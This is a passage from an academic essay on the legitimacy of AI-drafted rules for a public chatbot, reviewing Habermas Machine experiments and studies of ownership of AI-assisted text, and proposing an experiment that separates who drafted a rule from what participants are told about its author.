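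If models drafted better rules than people do, an instrumentalist would have reason to let them, and to drop the residents' votes if those then made the rules worse. Critics object that this reasoning could justify a wise dictator. An instrumentalist can answer that dictators seldom govern well for long, so the theory will hardly ever justify one. This is a reasonable answer about human rulers, who grow old, become corrupt and fear their rivals. Their record is much weaker evidence of how well a country would do under rules that a model drafted.

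Participants' approval of a model's drafts doesn't show that the drafts would have better consequences. A rule telling the chatbot to repeat a false story about the vote count could be very popular. To compare two rules by their consequences, the commission could have the chatbot follow each one with a different group of users, then check which group understood the certified result and the state of the court cases more accurately.

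Versions A and B produce the same sentence, so its direct effects are the same. But Arneson's standard applies to a form of government over time. If it also applies to drafting procedures, the comparison should cover all the rules each procedure would produce. Version B might save many assemblies from clumsy wording, but a flaw in a widely used model could spoil rules in all of them at once. Which version is more legitimate then depends on how often each happens, so the identical sentences in the example can't settle the question.

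People also disagree about which consequences are good. Residents who dispute whether dismissed court cases inform or mislead voters will dispute the results of the commission's test. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, tries to solve this problem with "impartial instrumentalism", which judges how well a system tends to make decisions without assuming any one conception of justice. In practice, it favours systems that promote decision-makers' knowledge and moral motivation.

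Neither version adds much to the residents' knowledge, since neither includes a briefing on election law. As for motivation, version B gives some influence to people whose employer may have a commercial interest in the result. A model that corrected the residents' factual mistakes could make up for this, but the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. Version A therefore does slightly better by Bennett's standard, at least until someone adds fact-checking to version B and limits the company's influence.

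Good consequences also depend on whether people keep accepting a rule. An accurate rule about the referendum will do little good if half the country ignores the chatbot because a machine wrote its instructions. A less polished rule might last longer if people thought of it as their own. An instrumentalist who rejects premise 1 may therefore still care who writes the rule, if writing it makes people more willing to accept it.

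## Whether people feel the rules are theirs

Experiments can test whether writing a rule makes people more willing to accept it, and whether they feel it belongs to them. Researchers have come close to testing both by comparing machine-written statements with human ones, asking writers how much they feel they own a text that AI helped produce, and surveying people about deliberation that AI would run. The results are easy to misread because people who discuss them often treat a finding about one attitude as a finding about another.

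### Five attitudes to a rule

Suppose the chatbot assembly has approved its rule. Researchers could ask the residents at least five different things about it:

| Attitude | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two rules do you like better? |
| Agreement | Do you personally agree with this rule? |
| Representation | How well does this rule capture your own view? |
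| Ownership | Do you feel that this rule is yours? |
| Acceptance | Should the chatbot follow this rule even if you disagree with it? |

A resident who wants the chatbot to decline to answer may disagree with both the postal worker's sentence and a draft that lists every allegation, but still prefer the sentence. Another resident may agree with every word of the sentence but not feel represented, because it leaves out the dismissed court cases, which matter most to her. A newspaper column can state a reader's view exactly without her feeling that the column is hers. Most people accept parking rules that they neither like nor think of as their own.

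Some researchers already ask separately whether people agree with a result and who led it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants spent 40 rounds working towards a shared description, then rated how far they agreed with it and how far AI had led it.

Perceived ownership, the feeling that a text or rule is one's own, is the closest of the five to authorship, but a person can have either without the other. Suppose a software fault stops one resident's paragraph from reaching the model, and she then misses the vote. Later she finds the clause she had asked for, about the certifying body, in the approved rule and takes it for her own work. She feels ownership of a rule she had no part in making. The postal worker might come to regret the words "still open" and disown the sentence, but would still have written it.

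In some theories of legitimacy, it still matters whether people feel the rules are theirs. Habermas requires that citizens be able to see themselves as the law's authors and that they be right about it. A survey can show whether they see themselves that way, but finding out whether they are right requires examining the lawmaking procedure.

### What the Habermas Machine experiments measured

The largest experiments on machine-written group statements tested the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues compared it with human mediators, using 439 people in 75 groups. The mediators were ordinary participants who were trained to write group statements and offered a bonus for each one their group liked best. Given one statement from each source, the groups preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

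This is a modest lead over amateurs. The experiment left out the critique stage, so it tested only the machine's first drafts. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings. But participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

The researchers used "endorsed" to mean agreement, since they asked, "do you personally agree with this statement?" They point out that people may endorse a statement that doesn't entirely match their view because they think it came from a fair process. If so, some answers partly reflected acceptance.

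The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote group statements, but the article does not say whether people in the 75 groups knew which of their two statements was the machine's. If they knew, a liking for machines could have raised the 56% figure, or a dislike of them could have lowered it. Otherwise, the figure reflects only the texts.

Sætra worries that people trust a machine's statement because it seems neutral. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern about the experiments in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025), they argued that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, and called for research into how such perceptions affect outcomes. Ratings that Tessler and colleagues collected from 155 outsiders give this worry some empirical support.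 The outsiders thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to represent the writer's own opinion, but no better at fairly summarizing the group's opinion.

The article reports no measure of ownership, but it describes an effect that might be related. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. The researchers suspected that people might like the revision merely because they had put work into it. To rule this out, they had another 245 people write critiques and then rate machine-written statements, some from a machine that had been given the critiques and some from one that had not. The groups ranked the statements based on the critiques higher, so the critiques did improve the text. Effort could still matter for ownership, because a text that people have worked on may feel more like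 theirs even if their work didn't improve it.

### Feeling represented by a machine's draft

At the end of each round, participants also chose the text that best expressed their current view. They picked the final group statement in two-thirds of rounds and the opinion they had written themselves in one-third. This is surprisingly good for version B, since people were choosing between a machine-written statement and their own words.

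Changes of mind explain only part of this preference. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, so in at least a quarter of all rounds they must have kept their view and thought the group statement expressed it better than their own. They had only five minutes to write their opinion. Many people would choose a polished paragraph over one they wrote in a hurry, and they might feel the same about a good newspaper column.

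Other projects have asked people directly whether machine-written text represents them. In generative social choice, a language model writes a short list of statements meant to cover the range of a group's opinions. The 84% approval that Lazar and Manuali discuss comes from a project of this kind.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person and drafted a short description of the value behind their answer, which the person could correct and approve. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph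 was fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest.

Participants in the moral graph project were in a better position than the residents in version B, because each approved a text about her own values before anyone combined it with the rest, while the residents approve only the group's text. An assembly could add this step by having the model summarise each paragraph and letting its writer correct the summary before drafting begins.

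High ratings like these show that a machine's draft can make people feel represented, but they don't show whether people thought of the draft as their own, or whether they would have felt less represented by sentences other participants wrote.

### Ownership of text written with AI

Most research on ownership is about people who write alone with an AI assistant. An early example, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), reports two studies, of 30 and 96 people, on postcards written with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they tended to put their own names on it without crediting the AI. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs.

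The second study compared the AI with a supposed human ghostwriter. Participants were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought it was a person. They were not very willing to credit either one publicly, so the gap between what they felt and what they declared was wider with the human. One possible reason is that a human ghostwriter, unlike a machine, could claim the text as their own.

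More recent studies also find that AI help reduces people's sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), generic AI suggestions lowered the average ownership score by 1.03 points compared with the baseline, and coaching from an AI persona lowered it by 0.85. Personalising the assistance raised the score by 0.43 points, which on average made up for less than half of the loss.

The evidence on personalisation is inconsistent, though. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that personalised AI undermined writers' sense of ownership, and Draxler and colleagues found that personalisation made no difference to the ghostwriter effect. The commission therefore shouldn't count on a model that imitates how the residents write to win them over.

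People's own contributions seem to affect their sense of ownership more reliably. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts for a story felt more ownership of the result. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people felt less ownership when AI acted as writer rather than editor, and more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers felt more ownership when an AI's comments were attached to particular places in their text.

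In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool for people who answer posts in online mental health communities. The tool could either write a complete first draft or suggest changes to a reply the person had already written. The person could accept, reject or edit each change. In interviews, 15 people who had tried the tool said they wanted help with their writing but did not want the AI to take over authorship. Their sense of ownership depended partly on how much of the text the AI supplied, but also on whether the intention behind the message was their own and whether they had the final say over how to express it.

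Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these feelings are, but their findings fit the other results and suggest a compromise for the assembly. Residents could write their own candidate sentences, then ask a model to improve them and accept only the changes they like.

The people Kim and colleagues interviewed also expected that once such tools were common, readers would begin to doubt even replies that a person had written without help. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". It could happen in version A, because any resident with a phone can ask a chatbot for a sentence. If the other residents suspect that the postal worker did this, they may feel much the same about version A's rule as they would about version B's.

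### From one writer to a hundred

These findings apply most directly to the postal worker, who would feel less ownership of the sentence if a machine wrote it. The other 99 residents in version A did not write the winning sentence, so we can infer little about them from the drop in ownership between writing alone and writing with AI. For them, the closer comparison is between a human ghostwriter and an AI one. If a human ghostwriter really is a rival owner, the 99 might feel that version A's rule belongs to the postal worker, whereas in version B no other resident has a better claim than they do. This is speculation from a study of postcards, but it goes against the usual assumption that a human-written rule must feel more like the group's own.

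Postcards and messages of support are also unusual texts, because much of their value comes from a particular person taking the trouble to write them. Few people expect that of a rule for a chatbot. People may care much more about whether the rule is fair and whether anyone listened to them, in which case the loss of ownership would be smaller for rules than for personal messages.

Writing more also adds less influence in a large group than it does for a single writer. Someone who writes a longer prompt for a story decides more of what goes into it. But if 99 residents each write 65 words, the average in the Habermas Machine experiments, and one resident writes 130, she supplies only 2% of the material. If everyone doubles the length of their paragraph, nobody's share increases, though people might still feel more ownership because they have put in more effort. It is hard to separate effort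 from influence in the studies of single writers, because a person who writes more usually puts in more effort and has more influence.

In *Reconfiguring Collaboration*, Otsuka and Murai (2025) studied two groups using an AI tool they had built for a Japanese method of group analysis. In this method, people write ideas on cards, sort them into clusters and give each cluster a statement. The tool proposed the clusters and statements, and the groups checked and edited them. One group analysed a survey from a past workshop in an hour and a half. The other spent 11 hours planning a new project that its members would have to carry out. They copied the statements onto cards by hand and reworded them until everyone was convinced.

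Participants found it easy to criticise the tool's statements because nobody in the room had written them. One said, "It's not our own writing", and meant this as an advantage. In version A, by contrast, a resident who criticises a sentence may offend the neighbour who wrote it. A group may therefore find it easier to rework a draft that none of them wrote into a text they all feel is theirs.

Participants agreed on conclusions before they felt the conclusions were their own. Even after 11 hours, one member of the second group was unsure whether he had said some things only because of the atmosphere, and wanted to look at the conclusions again alone or with his family. Otsuka and Murai attribute the delay to the AI doing its reasoning on a screen, where participants could not physically handle it. Their study can't establish this, because it had only two groups, which differed in task, length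 and method, and neither worked without AI. People often have second thoughts after a long meeting. Whatever its cause, the delay is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire that residents fill in minutes after the vote.

### Joining in and accepting the result

Before people can feel that a rule is theirs, they have to agree to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested whether AI discourages them from taking part. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, selected to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six jobs in a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising content, checking facts and aggregating opinions. Three of the descriptions gave the job to AI and three to humans. After each one, respondents said how interested they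 would be in taking part and answered questions about the deliberation's quality, such as whether it would make it hard for people like them to be heard.

Respondents were less willing to join when AI did the job, and expected the deliberation to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". The penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI for society or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw more risks.

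For a mini-public, this could be a serious problem. An assembly chosen by lot resembles the public only if the people who accept the invitation resemble those who refuse it. If residents who distrust AI stay away from version B, those who attend will probably be more inclined to approve a machine's draft, and the commission will learn less from their approval about what everyone else thinks. The commission could check for this by asking people their opinion of AI before it tells them how the assembly will work.

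However, the respondents were judging a short description, and none of the 12 jobs was explicitly to draft the text people would vote on. People may react differently once they have used such a system. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a program that joined discussions about AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the program compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from experts' answers and raised one that was missing. It widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. This shows that people can use a machine's contribution when they know its source, but not that they would let a machine write their rules.

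Acceptance of a decision matters most among people who lose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this acceptance with 181 online workers. The participants voted on proposals about work, such as raising the US federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and saw a notice that an AI model had generated the proposals from interviews with people in the study. Some then explored a map of other people's predicted positions, where they could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. All the participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

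Participants who used the map saw the decisions as more legitimate than non-users did. They also reported more trust and a better understanding of people who disagreed with them. The map did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, partly because hearing different views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

Fulay and colleagues did not vary who drafted the proposals, so their results cannot show whether people would have accepted a human's proposals more readily. The results do suggest that an assembly can make defeat easier to accept without changing the drafter. A resident who wanted the chatbot to mention dismissed cases might accept losing more easily after hearing a recording of another resident explaining how a false story about missing ballots had led to threats against a relative who worked at a polling station. Either version could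 include such recordings.

What people say about a rule may not match how they behave under it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, measured behaviour directly. Participants played a game for money in which each did better by acting selfishly, but all did better if everyone cooperated. They then voted on whether to adopt a rule that penalised selfish play. A computer randomly either counted the votes or ignored them and made the choice itself, so some groups chose the rule and others had the same rule imposed on them.

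The rule increased cooperation more in groups that had chosen it by vote. People who vote for such a rule may already be more cooperative, but the researchers could allow for this because they knew how everyone had voted, including in the groups whose votes the computer ignored.

This result gives some support to version B, because choosing the rule changed how participants behaved even though the researchers had written it and participants could only accept or reject it. But no group in the experiment wrote its own rule, and doing so might have increased cooperation further. A player in a small group also has much more influence over the vote than one of 100 residents, let alone one of millions of voters.

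### Separating the drafter from the label

None of these studies takes people through both version A and version B and compares how much they feel the resulting rule is theirs. Running the two versions side by side would not be enough, because they differ in several ways at once. The candidates come from different writers, the residents know this, and only version A lets residents write their own. A better experiment would vary who drafted the candidates separately from what participants believe about the drafter.

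Suppose researchers recruit many online assemblies of 20 people and give each the question about the chatbot. Every member types a paragraph of opinion and then writes one candidate sentence. The researchers explain beforehand that chance will decide whether the ballot uses members' sentences or drafts that a model writes from the paragraphs. Members therefore do the same work in every assembly, and nobody has reason to feel cheated if her sentence goes unused. Half of the assemblies vote on four members' sentences, and the other half on four of the model's drafts. The researchers then vary what they tell people about the source:

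| | Told that members wrote the candidates | Told that a model wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| **Members wrote them** | True | False |
| **A model wrote them** | False | True |

If members feel less ownership whenever they believe a model wrote the candidates, even when people wrote them, they are reacting to the idea of a machine. If they feel less ownership of the model's drafts even when they believe people wrote them, the cause must be the texts themselves, perhaps because the drafts are smoother or vaguer. The researchers could add a fifth group of assemblies that follow version B exactly, where members write only paragraphs and know that a model will draft the candidates. If these members feel less ownership than those in the assemblies that correctly believe a model wrote the candidates, then the chance to propose a sentence of one's own matters, even to people whose sentences are never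 used.

In some assemblies, four people would recognise their own sentences on the ballot and know if the label was false. The researchers would have to tell them the truth and analyse their answers separately. Those answers would show how much more ownership the actual writers feel than everyone else.

Two of the four combinations require the researchers to lie to participants and correct the lie afterwards. An electoral commission could hardly do this with a real rule. The researchers could test the labels more honestly when a member and the model have independently written the same sentence, as in the chatbot example. They could then truthfully tell some people that a member wrote it and others that a model did, though neither group would hear that both had. Such matches will be rare except for short, simple rules.

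The number of participants depends on how alike people in the same assembly are. Members of an assembly all read the same candidates and live with the same winner, so 20 members provide less information than 20 unconnected people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two conditions, at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need roughly this many people in each:

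$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Here *m* is the size of an assembly and *ρ* is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between assemblies. If *d* is 0.3 and *ρ* is 0.05, assemblies of 20 require about 340 people per condition, or 17 assemblies. The four conditions in the table would need about 1,360 people, roughly a quarter as many as took part in the Habermas Machine experiments. Assemblies of 100 would require over 1,000 people per condition, so it makes sense to start with small assemblies and repeat the most interesting comparison at full size.

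The researchers should ask about all five attitudes separately. They could also adapt the questions in *AI Personalization Paradox*, which asked writers how far AI had contributed to a text's ideas, organisation and wording. A resident might credit the model with the wording and still feel the idea was hers. The researchers should also ask who people think really wrote the candidates, since authorship spillover could lead some to disbelieve a true label.

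Members should answer once after the vote and again a month later, when the mood of the meeting has worn off. In the second session, the researchers could show each member an answer from the chatbot that follows the rule but that her side of the referendum would dislike. They could then let her give up part of her payment to have the rule replaced. Someone who says she accepts a rule but pays to get rid of it probably doesn't accept it very deeply. The researchers should analyze the members who voted against the winning candidate separately, because an average over the whole assembly could hide their resentment.

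Finally, the researchers should show the rule, with the same labels, to people who, like most of the chatbot's future users, were not in any assembly. If they accept one version's rule more readily than the other's, it can only be because of the text or what they have heard about where it came from.
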